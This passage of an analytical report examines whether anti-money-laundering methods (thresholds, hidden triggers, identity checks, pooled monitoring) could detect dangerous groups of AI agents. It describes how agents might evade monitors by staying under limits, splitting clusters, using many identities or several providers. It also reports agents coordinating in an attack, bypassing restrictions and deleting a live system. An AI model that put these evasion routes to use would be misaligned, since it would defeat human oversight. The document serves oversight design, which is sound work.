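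In September 2025, FinCEN replaced the order with one that had a $1,000 threshold. The average transaction at Novedades was between $300 and $450, so the change would probably exempt most of the shop's business, but it also allows larger transactions to go unreported. The area covered grew to include parts of Arizona and then New Mexico. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), which runs from September 2026 to March 2027, covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico. It gives businesses 30 days to file instead of 15 and exempts those that the injunctions protect. FinCEN has also dropped a separate, six-year-old plan to lower a threshold for records of cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

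### Fixed limits on groups of agents

An overseer of AI agents might review every cluster that has more than 100 members, sends more than 10,000 messages a day or uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to respond by staying just below any such limit, for example by slowing a burst of transactions that would trigger an automatic brake. They relate this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They offer no experiment to support the prediction, but it is plausible. Even an agent with no wish to hide could learn to avoid large bursts if it is rewarded for finishing quickly and large bursts lead to delays.

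Whether staying under a limit is a problem depends on what the limit is for. If it exists because bursts of transactions can set off a crash, an agent that slows down to stay under it is doing what the limit was meant to achieve. But cluster size is only a rough sign of capability, so if the limit is 100 agents, a group that stays at 99 may be just as dangerous as one with 101.

Engineers also split systems into small parts for ordinary reasons. Small parts are easier to test, can run at the same time and can restart separately after a failure. Security engineers give each part only the permissions it needs. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this themselves, along with dividing the market into compartments with barriers between them. An operator who followed their advice could end up with many small, loosely connected clusters, which is also what deliberate splitting would produce.

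A law against deliberately splitting up agents would therefore be hard to enforce from the interaction network alone, because there is nearly always a legitimate technical reason for the split. The agents' written instructions may help more, since an instruction to stay under the review limit would be much better evidence of purpose than a series of $9,000 deposits. But an agent that learned by trial and error to avoid the limit might have no such instruction.

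Adding up agents' capabilities is also harder than adding up cash. An overseer can total the messages, money and computing power that one owner's agents use, but capabilities don't simply sum. Two clusters of 50 agents might be halves of one project, or a travel service and a payroll service that never interact. If the overseer combines all clusters with the same owner, every large company will exceed the limit. If it combines only clusters that work on the same task, it needs to know what each one is working on. Either method can also fail when one person controls agents under several names.

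The choice of period involves a similar compromise. Adding a limit over a longer period catches more slow activity, but the overseer must also review more harmless users whose use is steady. Suppose the limit is 100 hours of chip time a day. A group that uses 90 hours every day never reaches it. A second limit of 1,000 hours over 30 days would catch that group, but also any business that averages more than about 33 hours a day.

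Fixed limits also go out of date. GAO calculated that the 1972 threshold of $10,000 would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation, and that this adjustment would have reduced the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Limits on computing power could go out of date much faster. If typical use doubled every year, a limit set at ten times typical use would catch the typical cluster after about three years and four months.

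### Hidden triggers

Tomašev and colleagues would make the triggers changeable and hide them from everyone in the market, much as companies don't know exactly what a financial auditor will check. The older border-style orders are a precedent, because businesses had to keep the lower threshold secret from their customers, who therefore had no reason to change their behaviour.

One objection to hidden triggers is that people should be able to know the rules they are held to. How serious this is depends on what a trigger leads to. A customer reported under a secret order had lost some privacy but had not broken a rule, and the business that could be fined had a copy of the order. A hidden trigger that leads only to a review of an agent cluster is similar. But Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that crossing certain capability thresholds could automatically quarantine agents and restrict their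 resources. If this happened to a payroll company's agents, the company would suffer a serious penalty for crossing a threshold it could not have known about.

A reasonable compromise would be for the overseer to publish what agents may not do and what can happen to them, and to hide only the signals that prompt a review. The overseer would then need to give the owner a reason for any lasting restriction, and the owner could challenge that reason. In an emergency, the overseer might have to halt an agent before explaining why, but the explanation should follow soon after.

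Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The public comment requirement lets businesses tell an agency about costs it has overlooked, and the Ninth Circuit thought FinCEN had overlooked such costs. The public can't comment on a trigger it doesn't know about, so an independent body would have to check whether the triggers work and whom they affect. The triggers are also unlikely to stay secret, since people can learn a little about them from each visible intervention. This is a good reason to change them regularly, but frequent changes make it harder to measure how well any one version worked.

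### Reviewing clusters at random

An overseer could avoid some of these problems by replacing the fixed limit with a chance of review that rises gradually with a cluster's size. If the monthly chance were 0.1% per agent, a cluster of 100 agents would have a 10% chance of review. If its owner split it into two clusters of 50, each would have a 5% chance, and the chance that at least one was reviewed would be 9.75%. The overseer could publish this formula, because splitting a cluster would barely lower the chance of review. Reviewers would still have to notice that the cluster they were examining was connected to another one.

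The disadvantage is that reviewers would have to examine many harmless clusters. With 50,000 clusters averaging 20 agents each, this schedule would produce about 1,000 reviews a month, which at 40 hours per review is full-time work for roughly 270 people. Most small clusters would also escape review, since a cluster of five agents would have only about a 6% chance of being reviewed in a year, however capable its members were.

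## Layering and divided identity

Layering hides who is behind an activity by passing money through many steps and owners, whereas structuring hides the activity's size. Someone running AI agents could similarly hide their role by spreading work over many accounts, copies and sub-agents. Under Premise 4, the pattern must survive this kind of concealment too.

### Why each step weakens the trace

Suppose a drug dealer's money goes to a company, which pays a second company abroad for consulting. The second company lends the money to a third, which buys a flat. To connect the flat with the drug sales, an investigator has to prove four links. If the investigator has an 80% chance of proving each link, independently of the others, the chance of proving all four is 41%. With eight links, it would be 17%.

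An extra account makes money harder to trace because it mixes the money with other funds. If an account receives $9,000 from a suspect and $91,000 from other people, then pays ten suppliers $10,000 each, nobody can say which supplier got the suspect's money. An extra owner can claim to know nothing about the earlier steps, and the investigator must check whether that is true. If the money passes through an extra country, the investigator must also ask a foreign authority for records and wait for an answer.

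Layering also has drawbacks for the launderer, because every helper wants a fee and might talk to the police. If each of ten helpers takes 2% and has a 5% chance of exposing the scheme, the launderer keeps 82% of the money and runs a 40% risk of exposure. These drawbacks are much smaller for someone who adds agents instead of people, because another agent costs little and takes no share, although its logs may be more complete than a person's memory.

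### Who holds, controls and benefits from an account

The person named on an account, the person who controls it, and the person who benefits from it may all be different. A student might lend her account to a recruiter, who uses it to move money for a drug dealer. The bank's records show only the student. Regulators use the term "beneficial owner" for the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. A company can't be a beneficial owner, so when a bank's customer is a company, the bank has to follow the chain of shareholders until it reaches people.

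The same division exists for AI agents. A wallet or developer account has a registered holder, someone instructs the agents, and someone benefits from their work. The principal is supposed to be the person responsible for all of this, but an overseer often sees only the account.

### How Dutch criminal networks changed

Some evidence on how launderers respond to stricter rules comes from iCOV, a body through which Dutch tax, police and other authorities share data. Researchers used its records from 2005 to 2019 to compare criminal networks before and after the EU announced its fourth anti-money-laundering directive in 2015. They started with 50 random suspicious transactions and the people and companies involved, then added others connected to these by up to two steps through family, ownership, work or shared bank accounts. They repeated this procedure five times. They then used a community-detection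 program to divide the network into clusters for each year, and matched the clusters from one year to the next.

After 2015, all clusters grew, by an estimated 2.8 members. Clusters with known laundering grew by 5.6 members more than that, and most of these additional members were companies. These clusters also became less densely connected and included more nationalities. Individual launderers gained about one more connection than people in clusters without known crime did.

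We would expect to see more companies and more countries if launderers were adding layers. Lower density would also make the clusters harder to find by searching for tightly connected groups. But the extra connections give investigators more ways to reach a launderer, so stricter rules may have made launderers easier to trace even as their clusters became harder to detect.

The evidence that the directive caused these changes is rather weak. The data contain only 7 to 17 laundering clusters each year. The number of companies in them had dropped steeply during the financial crisis and was returning to its earlier level, so part of the increase may be a recovery. Clusters with other kinds of crime changed in the same direction, and their density and mix of nationalities changed about twice as much. The researchers had no comparison country where the rules stayed the same, and they acknowledge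 that other events in 2015 could have had the same effect. Their sample also starts from reported transactions, so it mostly leaves out launderers whom nobody reported.

The directive also told EU countries to set up central registers of beneficial owners. The Dutch results can't show whether registers help, because the Netherlands opened its register only in 2020, after the data end. In principle, a register saves investigators from following a chain of companies across several countries. But someone who lets a company use their name will probably let it be entered in the register too. Even a false entry is of some use to the police, who can question the person named and prosecute the false statement.

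Access to information about who owns companies has narrowed. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022, and in March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring US companies to report their owners.

### Agents that don't last

A bank customer who opens a second account is still the same person, but it is less clear when two agents are the same. Suppose an operator copies an agent ten times, gives one copy new instructions and moves another to a newer model. An overseer trying to establish who is responsible can treat all the copies as equivalent because they have the same principal. For assessing capability, however, the upgraded copy is effectively a new agent, and earlier test results no longer apply to it. An identifier attached to the agent's account would not show this change.

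An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and bring it back under a new name with no record. The operator can also run many names at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, so that one person's agents appear to belong to many people. Agents also add nodes to the graph by creating sub-agents, often for innocent reasons. If an agent creates three sub-agents, each of these creates three more, and this continues for four generations, the graph gains 120 nodes that may all be gone within an hour.

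Moltbook, the forum for agents, shows how far agents can outnumber the people who own them. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found more than 1.5 million registered agents in the forum's exposed database but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Many of the agents did nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active ones, though its data may cover a different period. The number of owners could also be too high, since one person might register more than once.

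Anyone who counts these agents as independent will therefore greatly overestimate how much evidence they provide. If 88 agents recommend the same service, they may represent one person's opinion. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per owner and ρ is the correlation between cases with the same owner. With 88 agents per owner and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1.5 million agents are worth about 155,000 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 17,000. If some people own far more agents than others, the true number is lower still.

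This correction also affects the earlier estimates of how common dangerous clusters are. An overseer that tests 1,000 clusters and finds none dangerous can put the upper limit on their prevalence at 0.3% only if the clusters are independent. If 50 owners have 20 clusters each, and the correlation between clusters with the same owner is 0.5, the tests provide only as much information as about 95 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3%.

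### Linking many accounts to one operator

AI developers have had some success in finding a single operator behind many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says the companies used over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use of Claude, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

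The individual requests looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic connected accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, matching timing and technical details of the requests. Some of these technical details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

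These accounts had no need to contact each other, so a graph of messages between them might show no cluster. Anthropic found the groups by looking for what the accounts had in common. This is probably the best evidence that a pattern can still be detected when an actor divides its identity among accounts, but the method depends on information that a record of interactions doesn't contain. An overseer of agents could add a second graph, in which an edge means that two accounts share a payment method or send nearly identical requests.

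Linking accounts can also group unrelated people together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 860 per account, which might not look unusual for a business that runs coding agents. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies were using the same resellers. An analyst who treated everyone behind a shared reseller as one operator would have merged three competing companies.

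Another case from September shows how hard it can be to say who is using an account. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. A reseller network supplied the 5,380 accounts, while Moonshot controlled what went through them and saved some of the exchanges for training. The customers who made the requests did not know they were using Claude.

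The method has uses beyond distillation. Anthropic also traced more than 4,700 AI personas on over 20 dating apps to a single Chinese studio. In two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, many of whom presumably thought they were meeting different humans. Anthropic notes that the deception was not visible within any single conversation.

Anthropic competes with the AI companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly by the time it published. But OpenAI has reported similar activity, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

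These cases don't give a detection rate, because Anthropic can count the accounts it linked but not the ones it missed. Finding the accounts also didn't stop the activity, since the exchanges attributed to Alibaba alone in three months were more than nine times the total reported in February. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by around 90 to 99%, but Anthropic can measure this reduction only for collection that it recognises.

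### Identifiers for agents

The most direct remedy is to make every agent show whom it acts for. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a cryptographic identifier, listed in a central directory and linked to its owner. Agents created by other agents would need the same link. An agent that broke the rules could lose its identifier and have its whole transaction history examined. Agents could also be required to put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks, which they would lose if they behaved maliciously or negligently. With a $500 deposit, someone who wanted 1,000 false identities for such work would have to tie up $500,000. But small, honest operators would find the deposit harder to afford than a rich criminal would.

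A cryptographic identifier proves only that whoever signed a message has the right key. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identifier tied to that key would have led investigators to the company it was stolen from. People can also lend or sell a verified identity, as money mules lend their bank accounts.

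As of 2026, agent identity standards are less developed than the systems agents use to pay. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main protocols as of early 2026. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that includes identity checks, spending limits and a way to revoke access, was still a draft with limited use, but a payment protocol from Stripe and Tempo was already running. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

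Even perfect identifiers would solve only part of the problem, because they are most useful against one person who pretends to be many. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI. Investigators who knew this would have known whom to call, but not that the agents were working together. Separate principals can also cooperate under their real names.

### Customer checks by developers and computing providers

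Banks have to know their customers, and AI developers have voluntarily started doing something similar. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. By September, it was arguing that safe access to some biological research would require evidence about the user's account and institution, because a legitimate scientist and a weapons programme could make the same request. But a customer rejected by one developer can try another unless the developers share what they know.

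Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies that rent out computing power check their customers, as banks do. Above a set amount of computing, a provider would have to verify the customer's identity, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. Providers already bill customers for the hours they use each chip, so they could estimate the total computing without much new data. They could also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip that has gone abroad.

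The proposal anticipates some of the problems banks have had with thresholds. Egan and Heim want the government to revise the limit regularly and providers to cooperate so that customers can't avoid it by splitting their work among several companies. They also suggest that checking that a real legal entity is behind each account could stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.

But Egan and Heim designed the scheme to detect the training of very powerful models, and they explicitly exclude the computing needed to run models. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the US government asked developers to report training runs in 2023. If 1,000 agents each process 500 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, the group performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take about 32 years to reach the threshold. To catch this group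 within a day, the threshold would have to be more than 10,000 times lower, and it would then also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024 that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large training runs. It had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. Similar rules for AI agents are even less developed, so for now most checks on who runs a group of agents depend on individual companies' policies.

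### Privacy and agents that people host themselves

An agent may read its owner's messages, book medical appointments and look for a new job, so a register that ties every agent to a named person could become a detailed record of private life. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme can work without reducing privacy, because providers already know how much computing each customer uses. This is reasonable for amounts of computing, but a log of what someone's agents do reveals far more. In the Moonshot case, for example, Anthropic could see customers' internal code, login details and surveillance data when it investigated the forwarded requests.

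An overseer usually needs to know whether two agents have the same owner, not who the owner is. A registrar could verify each owner once and issue a code that all of that owner's agents carry. The overseer could then see which agents share an owner, and the registrar would release the name only if the overseer had a good enough reason. This would have reduced the confusion over Moltbook's 1.5 million agents without publishing the names of their 17,000 owners. A long record of one person's activity often reveals who they are, so the codes wouldn't make owners anonymous, and the registrar would become an attractive target for thieves. Still, this seems better than publishing owners' names or having no way to link their agents.

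Self-hosted agents are harder to deal with. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and run agents on it without an account at an AI developer or a cloud company. Neither kind of customer check would apply. Distillation may make this more important, since Anthropic warns that abilities copied this way could spread in openly released models without the original safeguards.

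Banning self-hosting would be a very broad response, because researchers, hobbyists and firms with confidential data have good reasons to run agents on their own machines. A more limited approach is to check identity when an agent needs something from others. A marketplace could require a verified owner before letting the agent take paid work, and a bank already has to identify the person behind an account. A self-hosted group that needs customers, money or rented computers would then have to identify itself somewhere. These checks would miss a group that already has what it needs or deals only with services that don't check identity.

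## Who can see enough of the network

An overseer can learn from identity checks who owns an agent, but not whom the agent works with. Premise 5 of the feasibility claim is that someone sees enough of the network to find the pattern. A single bank often doesn't see enough, because it sees only the payments its own customers make and receive.

### A ring across three banks

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have accounts at three different banks. Ana sends Ben $9,000 of drug money and calls it payment for a used car. A week later, Ben sends Carla $8,800, supposedly for building work. Carla then sends Ana $8,600 and calls it the repayment of a loan, so Ana has most of her money back and an innocent explanation for it.

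Each bank sees only two of the three payments. Ana's bank sees her pay Ben and Carla pay her, but not Ben's payment to Carla, which would complete the ring. The two payments it sees can look like those of its thousands of honest customers, who buy cars and lend money to friends. No program can find the third payment if it isn't in the bank's data, though anyone with all three could easily find the cycle.

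### Two trials of pooled monitoring

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has run two trials of wider monitoring through its Innovation Hub, both with simulated payments. *Project Aurora* (2023) covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers planted schemes that passed money through layers of accounts in several countries, or split it into sums below reporting thresholds. They searched for the launderers with fixed rules and with machine learning, using data from one institution, one country or all six countries.

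| Method | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with rules at separate institutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules, each institution alone | up to 25% | – |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | over 50% | about 40% fewer |
| Machine learning, all countries' data pooled | about 80% | over 75% fewer |
| The same, with privacy protection | about 75% | about 80% fewer |

Aurora is usually summarized as showing that pooling finds up to three times as many launderers with up to 80% fewer false alarms. Those figures come from comparing the last row of this table with the first.

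*Project Hertha* (June 2025), a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, asked the narrower question of how much it would help banks if the operator of a national payment system looked for laundering. The simulation covered a year, 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million payments. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each party. Each bank saw everything about its own customers, including cash and card use. Each method flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

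| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known kinds of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New kinds of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the payment system's help, banks found 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more in three new kinds of scheme that the programs had not seen in training. The overall gain is about 50 more accounts in every 1,000 illicit ones, which the researchers call "material, but small". The banks did best if their own models learned from past cases when to rely on the payment system's scores. If they had relied on those scores alone, they would have done worse than with no help.

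About 1% of accounts in Hertha were illicit, so each method flagged roughly as many accounts as there were to find. A method that found 49% of the illicit accounts was therefore wrong in about half of its alerts. This is good by banking standards, but illicit accounts in Hertha were 100 times as common as dangerous clusters of agents, which we earlier assumed to be 1 in 10,000.

The Hertha researchers acknowledge that they didn't simulate business accounts and tested only one country's payment system. Experts designed the laundering schemes, so the results depend on how well those experts understand criminals. The payment system couldn't consult outside information, such as sanctions lists or company ownership records. For monitoring AI agents, the most important limit is that the payment system's model needed confirmed cases to learn from. Without them, it found only 6% of illicit accounts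 instead of 39%, and 92 to 95% of its alerts were false. An overseer of AI agents has almost no confirmed cases, so even a complete view of the network might help it much less than Hertha's main results suggest.

### Why Aurora's gains were so much larger

Much of the difference comes from the baselines. Aurora's headline result compares pooled machine learning with separate institutions that use fixed rules, so it combines the gain from machine learning with the gain from pooling. Switching from rules to machine learning raised detection from 25% to over 50% without any pooling. Pooling then raised it to about 80%, so it caught at most 60% more launderers. Hertha's baseline was banks that already used the same kind of machine learning, so its 12% measures only the benefit of seeing more of the network.

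A large gap remains between 60% and 12%. One likely reason is that most of Aurora's planted schemes ran across institutions and borders, and pooling helps with schemes of that kind. Hertha included ten kinds of scheme, some with few accounts and one with no network pattern. It found that the payment system helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at different banks, and doubled accuracy for some of these. Hertha's banks also knew more about their own customers, so they had less to gain from outside information, and they received only a risk score, whereas Aurora's pooled programs could analyse everyone's payments together.

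Neither trial shows what would happen with real data. Aurora assumed that every institution records the same fields in the same format with nothing missing, and that launderers don't change their methods. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page, last updated in July 2025, describes a second phase that aims for real-world tests.

The comparison suggests that a wider view of AI agents would most help observers who know little about each agent. A payment processor that sees only amounts could gain a lot from others' data. A developer that can read an agent's messages may already have much of the evidence it needs, unless the dangerous work is split with agents that run on other companies' models.

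### Pooling real customers' data

In July 2020, five large Dutch banks tried something close to Aurora with real customers' data by setting up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), a joint company to search their combined payments for laundering. According to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*, the banks shared transactions of more than €100 with it. That is low enough to include everyday expenses such as rent and many medical bills. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* reports that privacy experts wanted a higher bar for sharing data, given the scale of the monitoring and the personal nature of bank records.

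The legal basis was also weak. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that Dutch law did not allow banks to monitor transactions jointly, although a planned law would have let them outsource alert generation to a joint company. The European Union then adopted its own rules. O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024) reports that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the EU rules.

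Article 75 of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation allows banks to form partnerships and share customers' details and transactions, but only for customers who pose a higher risk of laundering, who are in certain other listed situations, or about whom a bank needs more information to judge the risk. Supervisors must check the partnership before it starts. Each bank must make its own assessment before it acts against a customer based on another bank's information, and people must adequately oversee any use of AI to generate the information shared.

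These protections for customers are reasonable, but they make detection harder. Ana, Ben and Carla each look ordinary to their own bank, so no bank has a clear reason to share their details, and the ring becomes visible only after the banks have shared them. The rule about customers who need further checks might allow some of this sharing, depending on how broadly regulators read it. MLex's *EU financial crime fight to be supplemented with data sharing guidelines* (July 2026) reported that the EU's anti-laundering and data protection authorities were planning joint guidance on this article of the law.

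Singapore also limits sharing to customers who have raised suspicion. Its central bank launched the COSMIC platform for six large banks in April 2024. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, the banks can share information about customers whose warning signs meet set thresholds. The platform initially focused on three problems: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank that already suspects a company can therefore learn what the others know about it.

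The results seem encouraging but are hard to assess. Fintech News Singapore reports that COSMIC has led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports, close a "significant number" of accounts and identify suspicious networks, but gives no figures. Closing an account also doesn't show that the customer was laundering money. Sharing can make a mistake worse, because one bank's false suspicion may lead all six to close a customer's accounts. The central bank has recognised this risk and plans to weigh it as it adds more banks and kinds of crime over the next two years.

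In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing information with each other about suspected laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, so a bank can learn only from institutions that have joined and choose to answer. Mondaq's *Central Bank remarks on combatting financial crime* describes the EU's provisions as narrower than those of the US and Singapore.

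Apart from TMNL, these schemes mainly help banks investigate people who are already under suspicion. A trial announced by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026) goes further by combining data from five banks to train models that detect scams. Scams are a more promising target than laundering because victims often report them, which gives the models confirmed cases to learn from.

### Computing on data without sharing it

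Privacy-preserving computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, which might ease the conflict between pooling and privacy. Suppose three cloud providers want to know whether a customer has split its work among them to stay under a limit of 100 hours of chip time a day. Provider A rented the customer 40 hours. It adds a secret random number, 700, and passes 740 to Provider B. B adds its own 35 hours and passes 775 to Provider C, which adds 45 and returns 820 to A. A then subtracts 700 and gets the total of 120 hours, which is over the limit, without any provider revealing its own figure.

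This example also shows some of the method's weaknesses. If A and C share what they know, they can subtract 740 from 775 and learn B's figure. Better methods can prevent this, but no method stops B from entering a false number. The providers also have to know that they are reporting on the same customer, which they may not if the customer uses three names.

Searching a large network this way is much harder than adding three numbers. The BIS Innovation Hub's Aurora project first tried using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, on everything, but the encrypted data became too large to handle even with 70 gigabytes of memory. The project then encrypted only the details that identify people and added random noise to the rest. With data from all six countries, this reduced detection only from about 80% to 75%, so it may be possible to protect some data without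 losing much accuracy. Agents' messages are longer and less uniform than payment records, so they would probably be harder to process this way.

Another method is federated learning, in which each institution trains a model on its own customers' data and shares only the changes to the model. In Aurora, this found slightly under 70% of launderers, but it reduced false alarms by only 40% and missed many of the links between institutions. Ana's bank would get a better idea of what laundering looks like, but it still wouldn't see Ben's payment to Carla.

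Encryption also doesn't make people anonymous. Whoever has the key can recover the names, and the Aurora researchers warn that the law may still treat encrypted records as personal data. They add that outsiders might reconstruct some data from the shared changes to a model. A system that flags Ana also has to reveal her name to somebody to be useful. The technology can restrict who reads everyone's payments, but people who object to a machine searching them all will still have reason to.

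### One organisation, a shared platform and the open internet

How much an overseer of AI agents can see depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, and the overseer sees less in each than in the one before.

When one organisation runs every agent, it can in principle record everything, but it may not record the right things. Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found that few connect their agents on purpose, but that agents working for different employees can affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code. A log of direct messages would not include these interactions.

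Full access also doesn't guarantee prompt detection. Suppose a developer is testing its own model, and the model gets around a restriction and submits a false report to a public website. The developer can see about as much as any overseer could, but the report could still go unnoticed for weeks if nobody reads that part of the log. The Hugging Face attack went ahead even though all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

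Checking only a small sample of actions can cause such delays. Suppose an organisation's agents take 10 million actions a day and reviewers check a random 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If a group of agents takes 50 actions a day that would reveal its harmful activity, reviewers have about a 5% chance each day of seeing at least one, so the group would go unnoticed for about 20 days on average. Software that reviewed every action would find the group much faster, provided it could recognise the harmful activity.

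Some failures are obvious without monitoring. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. But a group of agents that is slowly becoming more capable may not disrupt anything, so it could go unnoticed.

The second setting is a shared platform, such as a marketplace where several organisations' agents work under agreed rules. The controlled market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would be one. The operator can require members to keep logs and can see what their agents do on the platform, but it normally can't see what each member's agents do among themselves, and members may refuse to reveal this to competitors. If three firms' agents each do part of a dangerous task internally and exchange only the finished parts, the operator sees a few ordinary-looking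 deliveries. Agents can also meet on the platform and continue their work elsewhere.

On the open internet, shared standards are voluntary. Reid and colleagues expect failures there to appear across whole populations of agents. Many of those agents belong to consumers, who can start using one without a compliance department's approval. An overseer has no log to request and has to rely on whichever companies the agents use.

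### What different companies see

Four kinds of company are well placed to observe agents on the open internet, and each sees a different part of the network.

| Observer | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text sent to its models and their replies, including messages from other agents | Agents on other developers' models or on their owners' machines |
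| Cloud provider | Computing rented, running time, and where network traffic goes | What encrypted messages contain and what the work is for |
| Agent platform | Messages, tasks and results on the platform | Everything that happens elsewhere |
| Payment system | Payer, payee, amount and time | Unpaid cooperation and what the payment achieved |

The model developer probably has the best view of a single agent, because it can read what the agent was asked to do. It sees less when a contract with a business customer prevents it from keeping the text, and it sees only the agents that run on its own models.

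Suppose one developer's models power 30% of all agents, and each dangerous group consists of five agents chosen at random. The chance that the developer serves at least one agent in a group is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the chance that it serves all five is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. It would therefore see some part of most dangerous groups, but very few in full. In practice, one owner's agents often use the same model, so a developer would see all of some groups. An owner who wanted to avoid this could use models from several developers.

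Cloud providers can notice when an agent rents more machines or copies itself to new ones. Bollinger and colleagues consider unexpected connections and replication a valuable sign, but say outsiders can rarely detect either unless a regulator gives them access to the providers' data. They also found that the companies with the best view of agents' traffic are not the ones that currently monitor for AI safety risks.

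Denton makes the case for payment systems in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. Denton argues that agents become far more capable when they can spend money, because they can hire people, rent computers and buy advertising. Payments are also easy to count, and most pass through a few companies that can observe and block them. Governments already use these companies to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, limiting how much agents can spend and flagging unusual payments. In an emergency, the companies could cut off an agent's access to money and restore it if the alarm proved false.

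This is a stronger argument for using payment systems to control agents than for using them to detect problems. In one of Denton's own examples, a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him first. The journalist could see that something had gone wrong, but the payment record would look like an ordinary grocery purchase. Payment records are even less useful when agents don't need to pay each other. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board, and OpenAI itself had set them to work, so a spending limit might not have hindered them much.

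Agents can also hold digital currencies without a bank, which complicates Denton's proposal. He replies that agents usually have to convert these currencies into ordinary money at some point, and that exchanges and issuers of dollar-backed coins can act as checkpoints. This seems right for agents that need to buy things in the ordinary economy. It is less convincing for groups that only buy services from other agents, as they can on x402, where payments are public but wallet owners aren't publicly identified.

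Hertha suggests that payment data could realistically supplement other monitoring. On its own, the payment system performed slightly worse than the banks, but its scores helped them find accounts they would have missed. Similarly, a payment company could tell a model developer that an agent had started to pay for an unusual amount of computing, and the developer could then read what the agent was doing.

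### Why nobody combines these views

Reid and colleagues describe gaps in governance that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Detection across the population of agents is a coordination problem of this kind, because the evidence is divided among companies that have little reason to combine it. A developer that shares its records bears the cost and may reveal secrets to competitors, while others get most of the benefit. If one large company stays out, the others' combined records may still miss the link that matters, just as Ana's bank misses Ben's payment.

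Technical obstacles also make it harder to see enough of the network. One company may identify an agent by its account, another by the address of a rented machine and a third by its wallet. Until agents carry common identifiers, nobody can reliably tell that all three belong to the same agent. The companies also have no shared format for their records. Banks agree on what a payment is, but a "task" on one platform may be a hundred separate messages on another.

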